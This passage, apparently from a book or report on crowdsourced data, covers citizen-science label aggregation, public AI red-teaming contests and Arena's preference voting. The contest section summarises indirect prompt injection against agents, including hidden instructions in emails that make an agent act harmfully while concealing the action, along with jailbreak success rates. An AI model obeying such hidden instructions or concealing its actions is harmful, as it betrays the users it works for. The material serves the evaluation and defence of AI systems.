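However, even a simple count of completed work can tempt people to skip questions. In earlier rounds of Galaxy Zoo, a few volunteers labelled hundreds of galaxies "star or artifact", an answer that let them skip the remaining questions. Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues (2025), in *Galaxy Zoo*, suggest that these volunteers wanted either to see more pictures or to raise their totals. In their own round, Cosmic Dawn, they asked follow-up questions after that answer and found no further cases.

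### How clicks become a label

Snapshot Serengeti shows the usual process. It has 225 automatic cameras in Tanzania's Serengeti National Park, and volunteers identify the animals in the pictures from a list of 48 species and groups. Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2015), in *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species*, explain that the project retires a picture, or stops showing it, when one of four things happens:

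- The first five people answer "nothing here".
- Ten people in all answer "nothing here".
- Ten people choose the same species.
- The picture has 25 votes for species of any kind.

The species with the most votes becomes the label. One picture drew ten votes for spotted hyena, two for warthog and one each for jackal and wildcat, so the project labelled it spotted hyena. Another drew five votes each for impala, Grant's gazelle and dik-dik, with the rest spread across other species. The project labelled it impala, which was correct, even though the three species had tied. The label alone doesn't show this difference, so the project also publishes a measure of how much volunteers disagreed.

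Projects can check the volunteers as well as the pictures. Some mix in test items that experts have already labelled. Others compare each volunteer with everyone else. Some rounds of Galaxy Zoo calculated k, a volunteer's average agreement with other people on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave that volunteer's votes the weight

w = min(1, (k / 0.6)^8.5)

A volunteer with an agreement of 0.6 or more gets full weight. The weight drops to 0.21 at an agreement of 0.5 and to 0.003 at 0.3. Pearson and colleagues did not use this weighting formula in Cosmic Dawn, because it would have affected only 0.8% of logged-in volunteers.

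### What extra votes can and cannot fix

Suppose five volunteers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

A majority vote therefore turns five mediocre answers into a fairly good one. But voting can also make answers less accurate. If a picture is so misleading that each person has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time.

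Mistakes are also rarely independent, because volunteers see the same blurred picture and read the same tutorial. If the errors of any two volunteers have correlation r, the average of n votes varies as much as the average of a smaller number of independent votes:

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.1, 100 volunteers count as about nine independent ones. Adding more volunteers can never raise that number above 1/r, or ten.

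Snapshot Serengeti shows the effect of shared mistakes. Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues found in *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (2016) that a single volunteer was right about 85% of the time, five volunteers 90% and ten 95%. Accuracy levelled off at about 98% after 20 volunteers. If the mistakes had been independent and every picture equally hard, five volunteers would have reached at least 97%. An organiser who relied on a formula with those assumptions would have collected too few votes.

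### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Weighting volunteers by one overall score wastes information, because someone may be excellent at recognising zebras and hopeless with gazelles. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates a full table of errors for each person, even if nobody knows the right answers. It works as follows:

1. Give each item a provisional label, such as the majority's choice.
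2. Treat these labels as correct, and work out how often each person gives each answer for each kind of item.
3. Use these error tables to recalculate the probability of every possible label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities, until the results stop changing.

In step 3, the method scores each possible label by multiplying how common it is by the chance of each person's answer if that label were true. Suppose a picture shows either a jackal or a hyena, which are equally common. Anna says "jackal" for 90% of jackals and 10% of hyenas. Ben and Carla each say "hyena" for 60% of hyenas and 50% of jackals, so their answers carry little information. For this picture, Anna says "jackal" and the other two say "hyena". Leaving out the equal frequencies, which don't affect the result, the score for jackal is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225 and the score for hyena is 0.1 × 0.6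 × 0.6 = 0.036. The picture therefore has an 86% chance of showing a jackal, although the majority said hyena.

The result also depends on how common each animal is. Snapshot Serengeti's cameras photographed spotted hyenas about nine times as often as jackals. Starting from that ratio lowers the chance that the animal is a jackal to about 40%, so the label changes to hyena.

The method assumes that volunteers make mistakes independently once the true label is fixed, and needs most of them to be right often enough for the first labels to be useful. If most volunteers share a misconception, it will rate the few who know better as unreliable. *Cosmic Collisions*, a project on the shapes of distant galaxies, uses a similar method. *Cosmic Collisions I* (2026) describes how the project repeatedly recalculated volunteers' reliability and the weighted votes for 14,691 objects until both stabilized.

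### How volunteers compare with experts

Swanson and colleagues checked Snapshot Serengeti's labels against experts' answers for 3,829 pictures. The volunteers' combined answer was right for 97.9% of them, compared with 96.6% for individual experts. The comparison slightly favours the volunteers. When an expert and the volunteers disagreed, two of the researchers decided who was right. When they agreed, the picture was rechecked only if the expert had marked it as difficult, so some shared mistakes probably counted as correct.

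Accuracy also varied widely between species. Volunteers' labels were right for every giraffe, but for only 70% of jackals and 50% of aardwolves. Accuracy was still low after 30 votes for some very rare animals, such as civets and striped hyenas, and the researchers note that people are especially eager to report rare animals. Labels were less reliable when volunteers disagreed. On a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (votes are evenly spread), 99.8% of labels with a score below 0.5 were right, compared with 85% of those above it. Experts could therefore check only the disputed pictures. *Aggregating User Input in Ecology Citizen Science Projects* reports that another way of combining the votes reached 98.6% accuracy with fewer volunteers per picture.

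Galaxy Zoo's labels contain an error that voting can't remove. Distant galaxies look small and faint, which blurs their spiral arms, so volunteers tend to call them smooth. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (2013) points out that experts and software must have the same problem to some degree, so comparing volunteers with experts would not fully reveal it.

To correct the votes, the project's researchers grouped galaxies by true size and brightness and assumed that each group had the same mix of shapes at every distance in their data (*Labeling Bias in Galaxy Morphologies*, 2018). If volunteers called 60% of a group's nearby galaxies spiral but only 40% of its distant ones, the researchers would attribute the difference to blurring and raise the distant galaxies' spiral votes. The correction was small for galaxies within about a billion light years. But Lintott et al. (2010) estimated in *Galaxy Zoo 1* that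 about 6% of galaxies were in groups where the correction changed more than half of the classifications.

The correction would erase part of any real change in galaxies over time. Pearson and colleagues left it out of Cosmic Dawn to avoid this, because their galaxies covered a much wider range of distances. Corrected labels can also still be wrong. *Galaxy Morphological Classification Catalogue of the Dark Energy Survey Year 3 data* (2021) reports that a model trained on corrected labels disagreed with some of them in ways that made the labels look doubtful.

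Volunteers are also better at narrowing a search for rare objects than at making the final identification. In Cosmic Dawn, they looked for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of galaxies behind them. Three searches produced partly overlapping lists of 179, 467 and 501 possible lenses. After a first check, 122 candidates remained, and experts accepted 57 of them.

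**Gravity Spy** trains volunteers in stages to sort the bursts of noise that disturb LIGO's gravitational-wave detectors. Beginners see only pictures of two kinds of noise that a model has classified with high confidence, and can also answer "none of the above". Those who do well on test items move up to levels with more kinds of noise and harder examples. *Gravity Spy* (2016) notes that most citizen science projects retire an item after a set number of votes. Gravity Spy instead decides when to retire an item by combining the model's confidence with volunteers' answers, weighted by their past performance.

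In *Gravity Spy*, Zevin, Jackson and colleagues (2023) report that they first planned to use the model's most confident labels as test items. The model was sometimes confidently wrong, so they used experts' labels instead. This avoided the problem with the card game that penalised players for correcting its classifier.

*Teaching Citizen Scientists to Categorize Glitches using Machine Learning Guided Training* (Jackson, Østerlund and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised experiment that tested staged training with 386 new volunteers. Those who worked through the levels got 90% of test items right, while those who started with the full list of categories got 54%. Most of this gap probably comes from the shorter lists at the lower levels. When both groups used the full list, the staged group scored 56% and the other group 46%. Only 15 people from the staged group were in that comparison, and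 they had already passed three levels, so they may have been better volunteers to begin with.

The effect on participation is more convincing. People in the staged group classified 228 items on average, compared with 121 in the other group, and 10% of them left without classifying anything, compared with 29% of the other group. The experiment can't show whether they stayed because the work was easier or because they enjoyed unlocking levels, which Zevin and colleagues describe as a game feature that other projects lack.

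Project Discovery gave players of the space game EVE Online a similar task, with in-game rewards. Players looked at microscope images of human cells and marked where in the cell a protein appeared. In 2018 the project's researchers reported in *Nature Biotechnology* that 322,006 players had made nearly 33 million classifications in a year. The researchers combined the players' labels with a deep-learning model, and the resulting system reached an F1 score of 0.72. This score isn't comparable with Snapshot Serengeti's 98%, because one protein can appear in several parts of a cell and F1 penalizes both missed and extra answers. Project Discovery shows that a commercial game can supply labels on a very large scale, and that those labels can add to what a model learns from experts.

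### Models that choose what volunteers see

Zoobot, a model trained on Galaxy Zoo's labels, predicts what share of volunteers would give each answer about a galaxy and how uncertain that prediction is. In Cosmic Dawn, at least 40 volunteers classified each of 16,671 images. Pearson and colleagues trained Zoobot on these votes, then used it to decide which of another 30,676 images volunteers still needed to classify. If the model was 90% confident that fewer than a fifth of volunteers would see any features in a galaxy, it retired the image. Volunteers classified the rest, and the researchers retrained Zoobot on the new answers every week.

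Zoobot retired 78% of the second batch early, including 528 images that no volunteer saw. The average number of votes per image fell from 40 to 14, and volunteers spent more time on interesting galaxies. Pearson and colleagues report that Zoobot predicted the majority's answer to the first question perfectly in a test limited to images on which volunteers largely agreed, but the model had trained on those same images. It did worse on more subjective questions, such as how tightly a galaxy's spiral arms wind.

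Filtering also hid some of the best finds. Near the end of the project, the researchers used a phone app to show volunteers 22,587 galaxies that had not received a full set of votes, mostly because Zoobot had retired them. This search found 21 of the 57 gravitational lenses that no other search had found. A company that let a model choose which chatbot replies people checked would face the same risk, since the model could filter out unusual failures along with the easy cases. Showing people a random sample of the rejected replies would help measure this loss.

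About a third of Zooniverse projects were using machine learning by June 2025, according to Zooniverse's *Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning in Public-Engaged Research* (2025). Volunteers had raised concerns about ownership, choice and trust, and Zooniverse responded with workshops, surveys and, in September 2026, an ethics framework. *A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse* (Burgess and Blickhan, 2026) reports that the main worry in a survey with more than 1,400 responses was that AI would harm data quality.

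Zooniverse's *AI Ethics Framework* requires research teams to tell volunteers whether a project uses machine learning, and to explain how and why. Saying only that the data will train a model is not enough. But projects normally have to publish their classifications within about two years of launch, so volunteers can't be sure who will eventually train models on their work. The framework also bars volunteers from using tools such as ChatGPT to classify items without permission, and warns teams against giving machines all the easy tasks, because newcomers may then have no way to learn.

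### When disagreement is not error

All these methods treat disagreement as a sign that somebody is wrong. That is reasonable when people are identifying a zebra or checking whether a chatbot gave the right date for a battle, but it is a mistake when they disagree because they have different values.

Galaxy Zoo's weighting formula shows how much damage this could do. Suppose volunteers judge a series of moral questions, and the same 70% always answer "wrong" while the other 30% always answer "acceptable". Members of the majority have an agreement of 0.7 and keep their full weight. Members of the minority have an agreement of 0.3, so their weight falls to 0.003. The weighted result is 99.9% "wrong" and 0.1% "acceptable", which almost removes the minority's view from the data. The Dawid–Skene method would have much the same effect, because it would estimate that the minority nearly always makes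 mistakes.

Test items could have a similar effect. Gravity Spy uses feedback to teach volunteers to see what experts see. On a moral question, "expert" answers would teach players the organiser's opinions, and rising accuracy would only mean that players had learned to repeat them.

A developer can avoid some of this by keeping the votes. *Galaxy Zoo* (2016) describes two ways to use them. Researchers can give each galaxy one label, or keep the share of votes for each answer and study those shares across many galaxies. Some models learn only from the winning answer, as in *The effects of image augmentations when training machine learning models in astronomy* (2026), so a 21–19 vote gives them the same label as a 40–0 vote. Zoobot learns to predict the shares, and a reward model could similarly predict what share of people would prefer each reply.

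Vote shares still don't show who disagreed or why. A 70–30 split could come from two groups with firm and opposite views, or from people who were all unsure and would answer differently tomorrow. To tell these apart, a developer would have to ask the same people again and link each person's answers. Even then, the vote share would not determine whether a chatbot should follow the majority, present both views or decline to take a side.

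A developer also cannot accept every answer, since some people will misread the question or click at random. Removing contributors who fail factual checks, such as a question about what the chatbot's reply said, would be safer than removing those who disagree with the majority.

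## Public red-teaming contests

In a public red-teaming contest, people compete to make an AI system break its rules. The organiser lists forbidden behaviours, such as revealing another patient's medical records, and gives players access to one or more models. A player who succeeds submits the conversation, and a person, a program or another AI model decides whether it counts. The organiser awards points for each success and usually gives prizes to the highest scorers.

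Some contests use capture the flag, a format from computer security in which players try to obtain a hidden piece of text, the flag. A program can instantly check whether they have succeeded.

### The open exercises

The hacker conference DEF CON held a large early contest in Las Vegas in August 2023. It drew 2,244 people over two and a half days, including 220 community college students the organisers had invited. According to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*, each player had 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model. The models came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others. Players picked tasks from a board like the one in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. KQED reported that players earned 20 points for getting a model to make a false claim about a historical political figure or event, and 50 for getting it to show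 bias against a group of people. Three winners each received a powerful graphics card.

The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, record 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which the judges accepted 2,702. Mistakes were easier to produce than forbidden behaviour. According to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*, the chatbots were fairly hard to trick into violating their own guidelines, but judges accepted 76% of submissions showing faulty maths, 61% of those showing false geography and 45% of those showing false legal information.

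The following year's contest required more evidence. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes how 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Players had to write a report arguing that the model did not behave as its documentation claimed, rather than submit a single bad reply. The judges considered whether the flaw was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the documentation. They received 200 reports and paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. They sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the player had shown that a known kind of failure could happen but not that it happened systematically.

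In September and October 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot of its programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the online red-teaming, which was open to any US resident aged 18 or over. Five organisations submitted seven applications for testing. NIST replaced dangerous material with harmless stand-ins. Players tried to make a television guide reveal plot spoilers, which stood for private or dangerous information. They also tried to make a meal planner ignore dietary needs and a travel planner invent facts.

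NIST (2025) counted it as a failure if an application released forbidden information or withheld information it was allowed to give. Counting both is valuable because if players earn points only for harmful replies, the data will contain no examples of a model being too cautious. Training on that data may make a model refuse too much.

The Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) hosted a smaller event that October. The organisers recruited from the 30 highest scorers in the NIST pilot and divided the recruits into two teams. The teams attacked office software from four companies and reported on whether NIST's list of AI risks was useful for planning such tests. Kennedy and colleagues do not report how many attacks succeeded at either event.

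In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought 54 experts from nine Asian countries to Singapore to test four models for cultural bias. The experts came from fields such as linguistics and sociology, and tested the models in English and in their own languages. The next month, 308 people from seven countries took part in an online round. The organisers asked players to write as ordinary users would, without trying to trick the model. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) says that annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 replies that the experts flagged as biased, and 1,887 of the 3,104 flagged in the online round.

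### The prize contests

The security company Gray Swan AI runs contests with larger prizes, and its participants make many more attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes its 2025 contest, which tested AI agents, models that can use tools such as databases and payment systems. Over about a month, almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. They made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the total number of successes, speed and being the first to break a model. An AI judge gave quick verdicts, which players could appeal to human experts at government AI institutes.

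The next contest covered only indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000. Players had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final message. In one of the 41 scenarios, the agent was supposed to look for urgent emails, and players had to make it mark an email about an important deadline as read.

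In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. Players could read a reply before deciding whether to submit it. They had 271,588 chats with 13 models, made 67,634 submissions and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of chats for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which have since been superseded.

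In September 2025, HackerOne, which connects companies with security researchers, and the training company Hack The Box ran a ten-day contest with 11 capture-the-flag challenges. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 were active. Success varied with difficulty, with about 98% of active players solving the first challenge and about 34% solving the last.

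However, Bozdemir and colleagues define an active player as someone who solved at least one challenge, which excludes everyone who tried but solved none. Completion fell from about 42% to 15% of all registrants. The fall reflects loss of interest as well as difficulty, since 47 active players never opened the last challenge. Of the 170 who did, 74 (44%) solved it.

### Successes per person and per attempt

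The table covers the contests that published enough figures to compare. Successes per person depend heavily on how long people played, and each contest counted attempts differently.

| Contest | People | Successes | Successes per person | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 | 2,702 | 1.2 | 15% of conversations, 42% of submissions |
| Singapore 2024, in person | 54 | 1,335 | 25 | 60% of flagged replies |
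| Singapore 2024, online | 308 | 1,887 | 6 | 61% of flagged replies |
| Gray Swan 2025 | almost 2,000 | over 62,000 | about 31 | 3.4% of attempts |
| Gray Swan 2026 | 464 | 8,648 | 19 | 3.2% of chats, 13% of submissions |
| HackerOne 2025 | 217 active | 1,772 | 8 | 84% of challenge launches |

Singapore's 60% and Gray Swan's 3% therefore can't be used to compare how prone models are to cultural bias and to hidden instructions. Singapore's rate covers only replies that players had already flagged as biased. HackerOne's 84% is high because a player could send many messages after launching a challenge. Zou and colleagues also report a 12.7% success rate for the 2025 Gray Swan contest, but that rate is per session instead of per attempt.

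The averages also hide large differences between players. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results, so doubling the number of players might not double the number of successes.

A low success rate per attempt offers little protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 39% chance of producing at least one success, and 1,000 attempts would have a 99% chance. But the successes against Claude Opus 4.5 were not spread evenly. Players made about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or about 320 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and players had divided their attempts equally, about seven scenarios would have had no successful attacks, but 24 had none. The model was apparently weak in some situations and much stronger in others, which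 a developer would not learn from the average.

### What the rates mean for ordinary use

An ordinary user's risk of harm also depends on how often anyone attacks the system, which a contest cannot measure. If one email in a million contained a hidden attack and 3% of such attacks worked, about three emails in 100 million would compromise an agent. If criminals began putting attacks in one email in a thousand, the rate would be a thousand times higher, even though the agent had not changed.

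Other conditions of the 2026 Gray Swan contest made attacks easier than in ordinary use. Players could read the conversation their attack would enter and knew exactly which action to cause, and the organisers asked companies to turn off the extra filters that normally protect their systems. But players had only a single turn to influence the agent, while a real attacker might adapt over several exchanges. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen.

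In NIST's pilot, ordinary users tried the same applications as the red-teamers, which allows a rare comparison. The table shows example scores for three applications from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. The first two columns cover only whether an application broke its rules. The last two combine several annotator judgements with the testers' own opinions.

| Application | Rule-breaking, red-teamers | Rule-breaking, ordinary users | Overall, red-teamers | Overall, ordinary users |
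|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 3.87 | 3.42 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 5.40 | 3.26 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 4.24 | 2.50 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

All three applications scored higher for rule-breaking with red-teamers than with ordinary users. But the size of the gap varied, and the television guide had a worse overall score with ordinary users because they rated it poorly. Three applications are too few for a general rule. Still, the scores suggest that a developer cannot estimate everyday risk by reducing a contest result by a standard amount. The developer would have to test ordinary use separately.

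Singapore's contest came closer to everyday use because players wrote ordinary requests. IMDA concludes that bias is "not uncommon" in such use. The experts found plenty of biased replies without tricks, but they were looking for bias and chose their questions accordingly, so the results don't measure how often other people would get such replies.

### Players find what earns points

Singapore's players got 86.1% of their successes with a single prompt. IMDA treats this as a sign of how easily the models produced bias, but the figure partly reflects the scoring. The organisers awarded three points for a success with one prompt, two for two prompts and one for three, which gave players a good reason to avoid longer conversations. The organisers favoured short exchanges because they wanted to turn them into a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. A benchmark made this way will miss any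 bias that appears only after a long conversation.

Players' habits also affect what a contest finds. The 2024 DEF CON contest let people challenge any claim in OLMo's documentation, including claims about everyday usefulness. Most tried to get past OLMo's safety filter, as one would expect at a hacker conference. McGregor and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted court papers citing cases a chatbot had invented. A contest where most people try to break filters could easily miss that kind of harm, because it happened without anyone attacking the chatbot.

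The same problem can affect red-teaming data from other sources. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or use such datasets for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026). They concluded that how these practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the user, the context and the kind of conversation. The people who write the list of forbidden behaviours decide which harms the data can contain.

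NIST's stand-ins let the public practise on harmless material such as television spoilers, but an application that reveals how a series ends may still keep medical records private, because its developer may have worked much harder on that. To justify the substitution, NIST would need to show that applications that leak more spoilers also leak more private information.

### When judges disagree

NIST wrote the rules for the applications itself, but annotators could not always tell whether an application had broken them. In the uncalibrated annotations, they answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times (15%).

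Singapore's annotators had to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful", and some wanted a sliding scale. In one disputed case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. A player flagged this as regional bias, but IMDA points out that many people in India look for a partner from their own region. Other players asked the model which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime. The model may have named whichever group came first in the question, and IMDA suggests testing this by reversing the order. In a third case, players gave a Thai idiom a false meaning that insulted women, and the model repeated it. This is a real failure, but it may be due to the model accepting users' claims too readily rather than to bias against women.

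Singapore's main finding about language was that annotators accepted 67% of flagged replies in regional languages and 49% of those in English. IMDA suggests that models' safeguards may be weaker outside English. Different judges may explain part of the gap, since IMDA's own staff judged the English replies and an annotator from each country judged the others. Players may also have been better at finding bias in their first language. Separating these explanations would require the same bilingual annotators to judge matched questions in both languages.

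Automatic judges also make errors. If the judges in the 2026 Gray Swan contest wrongly passed 1% of failed submissions, that would add about 600 false successes, or 7% of the total. The organisers limited the number of failures that reached the judges by letting players see a reply before submitting it. They based the pass mark on experience from earlier contests rather than tuning it on this contest's data. They also judged most attacks only once, and some successful attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same model. The original judgments were not necessarily wrong, since a model can answer the same message differently each time, but a developer would want to know how consistently a fault appears.

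### Repeated successes

A player who finds one weakness can use it repeatedly. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, but slightly reworded versions remained. One group of 63 nearly identical successes, all from one person, covered 21 scenarios and nine models. The group is useful evidence that a weakness is widespread, but as training data it is far less useful than 63 different attacks.

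Easy targets can also dominate the data. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for roughly 1,670 of the contest's successes, almost a fifth, while Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, accounted for about 60. The few attacks that beat Opus were more informative. When the researchers tried 44 of them on the other models, they worked 44–81% of the time, whereas attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. Giving the same points for every success therefore encourages players to collect the least useful attacks.

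The judges of the red-teaming contest at DEF CON 2024 wanted evidence of systematic flaws, but players kept sending single examples. On the first day, the judges added $50 awards for interesting examples and kept the $500 awards for systematic flaws. Players then began to mass-produce attacks on the filter to collect $50 each time, and by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying the small award for such attacks.

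Small payments did have a benefit. One security engineer, frustrated by early rejections, carried on after winning some awards of $50, learned what the judges wanted and won several larger awards. He earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the small awards. One case does not settle whether small payments crowd out enjoyment, but it shows why an organiser might keep a beginner's prize and limit how often anyone can win it.

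Other organisers have changed their scoring to discourage repetition. Singapore gave teams ten extra points for every ten unique successes, and five for covering at least four of the five types of bias. Gray Swan's 2025 contest had prizes for being first. In Singapore's next contest, which tested whether applications would leak data, the points for each challenge depended on how many people solved it, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). These rules encourage variety, but someone still has to decide whether a new attack reveals a different fault or the same one in new words.

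Organisers can also influence which model people attack. In the 2026 Gray Swan contest, each player saw the models under different random names, and the first name on the list was the default choice, so a famous brand did not attract more attacks. Most models faced about 130 to 160 players. But players could still switch to whichever model seemed easiest, so the comparison was not a controlled experiment.

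### Specialists and people with local knowledge

A large prize attracts people who are good at breaking AI systems, which helps a developer test whether an agent will reveal a password. It is less useful for finding insults that only Thai speakers would recognise, or assumptions about caste that an outsider would miss.

Before Singapore's first contest, participants from each country discussed which biases mattered most at home. Those from India prioritized caste, those from South Korea physical appearance, and those from Vietnam age, including prejudice against the young. A list written in one country would probably have missed some of these. The 2026 contest had more than 80 players from 14 countries. In the regional-language part, the best players from each country won prizes, so people could win without beating the best English-speaking hackers.

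A contest with multilingual players also needs multilingual judges. At DEF CON 2024, the organisers restricted entries to English because judges had difficulty with other languages, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. IMDA found that annotation was the hardest part of its project.

Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom helped organise these events, argue that public contests can cover harms that companies' own teams overlook. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) also see public participation as a way to focus on communities' concerns. Singapore's results support inviting local experts, but they are weaker evidence for open enrolment because IMDA and its partner institutes chose the 54 experts who attended in person. The CAMLIS organisers recruited the highest scorers from an open contest, which kept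 the people who were best at the tasks but could have excluded someone who had noticed an important harm that the tasks didn't cover.

### What happened to the data

Researchers have built several sets of tests from attacks made in the contests. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks from the 2025 Gray Swan contest, after checking them with a stricter AI judge, and used them to test 19 models. Most agents broke nearly all the rules in the test within 10 to 100 attempts per behaviour. Gray Swan planned to run the benchmark as a private leaderboard and update it through later contests. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 attacks from the 2026 contest. They published the testing software and 95 attacks on the open model Qwen that had not worked on any closed model, and offered to run the full set for others on request.

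Each partner company received the attacks on its own models and on open models, while the UK and US government AI institutes received all the attacks. Keeping most attacks private makes them harder for criminals to copy and for developers to train on just to improve a score. But it prevents most outside researchers from checking the judges' decisions or finding near-duplicates. If a company trains on its share, the benchmark, which comes from the same contest, will no longer be a fair test of its models. Testing them fairly would require new attacks, which is one reason to hold contests regularly.

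IMDA planned to turn Singapore's data into a benchmark for cultural bias. NIST used its pilot to develop a way of combining red-teaming with other tests, and published an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* in September 2026. At DEF CON 2024, successful reports led to changes in OLMo's documentation. While checking reports, the judges also found a fault in the contest's set-up rather than in OLMo's training. The connection between OLMo and its safety filter was more permissive than they had expected. When the filter detected a problem, it instructed the model to refuse, which did not guarantee a refusal.

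Developers also use contests to test defences they have already built. In February 2025, Anthropic invited people to try to get past new filters that block requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a week-long contest with eight levels. Such a test can show that a defence fails, or how much effort it takes to beat, even if nobody trains on the entries.

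None of these accounts compares a model before and after training on contest data. Dziemian and colleagues found that the benchmark's attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. They do not link this large improvement to contest data, and Google could have made the newer model safer in many other ways.

In a convincing test, the developer would train one copy of a model on contest attacks paired with safe replies, and another copy on an equal amount of ordinary safety data. New players would then attack both copies without knowing which was which. The developer would also have to give both copies harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would pass the attack test. This second check is especially important because, in earlier experiments with question-answering models, training on questions written to fool a model often made it worse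 at ordinary ones.

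## Public votes on AI answers

Arena is a public website where people compare AI models by voting on their answers. A visitor types a question and sees two replies side by side, from models labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes that A is better, that B is better, that they tie or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Each vote for A or B is the kind of preference judgement that developers use to train reward models.

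A group at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It became a company, LMArena, in 2025 and took the name Arena in January 2026. By June 2026 it had more than 10 million visitors a month and had collected over 82 million votes from 700 million conversations, according to its chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) puts the company's value at $3.1 billion. The company's revenue comes from a paid evaluation service, Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, and the customers include developers whose models it ranks.

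Voters earn no points, but they get free use of the models and the surprise of learning which ones they were talking to. The main fault of games that reward agreement is that players can gain by guessing what other people will choose. Public votes avoid this because there are no points to win, but for the same reason voters lose nothing by voting carelessly.

### From votes to scores

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, the same one that many reward models use, on a different scale. If models A and B have scores R(A) and R(B), the chance that a voter prefers A is:

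P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

Every 400 points of lead multiplies a model's odds of winning by ten. A model with a 100-point lead should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, of its decisive votes against the other model. Arena finds the scores that best fit all the recorded votes, so it can rank two models even if voters have never compared them directly.

Random votes bring the two models' scores closer together but leave the leader ahead, while hostile votes can reverse the order. Suppose 10% of the votes between these two models become random. The leader now wins 0.9 × 64% + 5%, or about 62.6%, and its lead shrinks to about 90 points. If the same 10% always go to its rival, the leader wins only 57.6% and its lead falls to about 53 points. The rival would catch up if about 22% of the votes were hostile.

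The top models are now much closer than 100 points. In the ranking that 凤凰网 reported on 23 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1,520. A model with a seven-point lead wins 51% of decisive votes against its rival, and hostile votes equal to 2% of the decisive votes between them would erase that lead. Places seven to ten were within two points of one another. 凤凰网 also reported that in September the leading model had a margin of error of ±5 points after 27,189 votes, so many neighbouring places are effectively ties.

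The site's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), reported checks on the quality of the votes as well as the ranking method. Experts also judged some of the same pairs of answers, and they agreed with the public slightly less often than with one another. This is reassuring for ordinary questions, but it does not show that either group was right about answers that neither could easily check.

### How voters' standards change

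Many preference datasets force people to choose one of two answers. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-examined part of a popular dataset made by paid workers and found pairs in which both answers gave harmful advice or false information. The workers could not reject both, so their choice was close to arbitrary. Arena's "both are bad" button solves this problem, but what people mean by it has changed.

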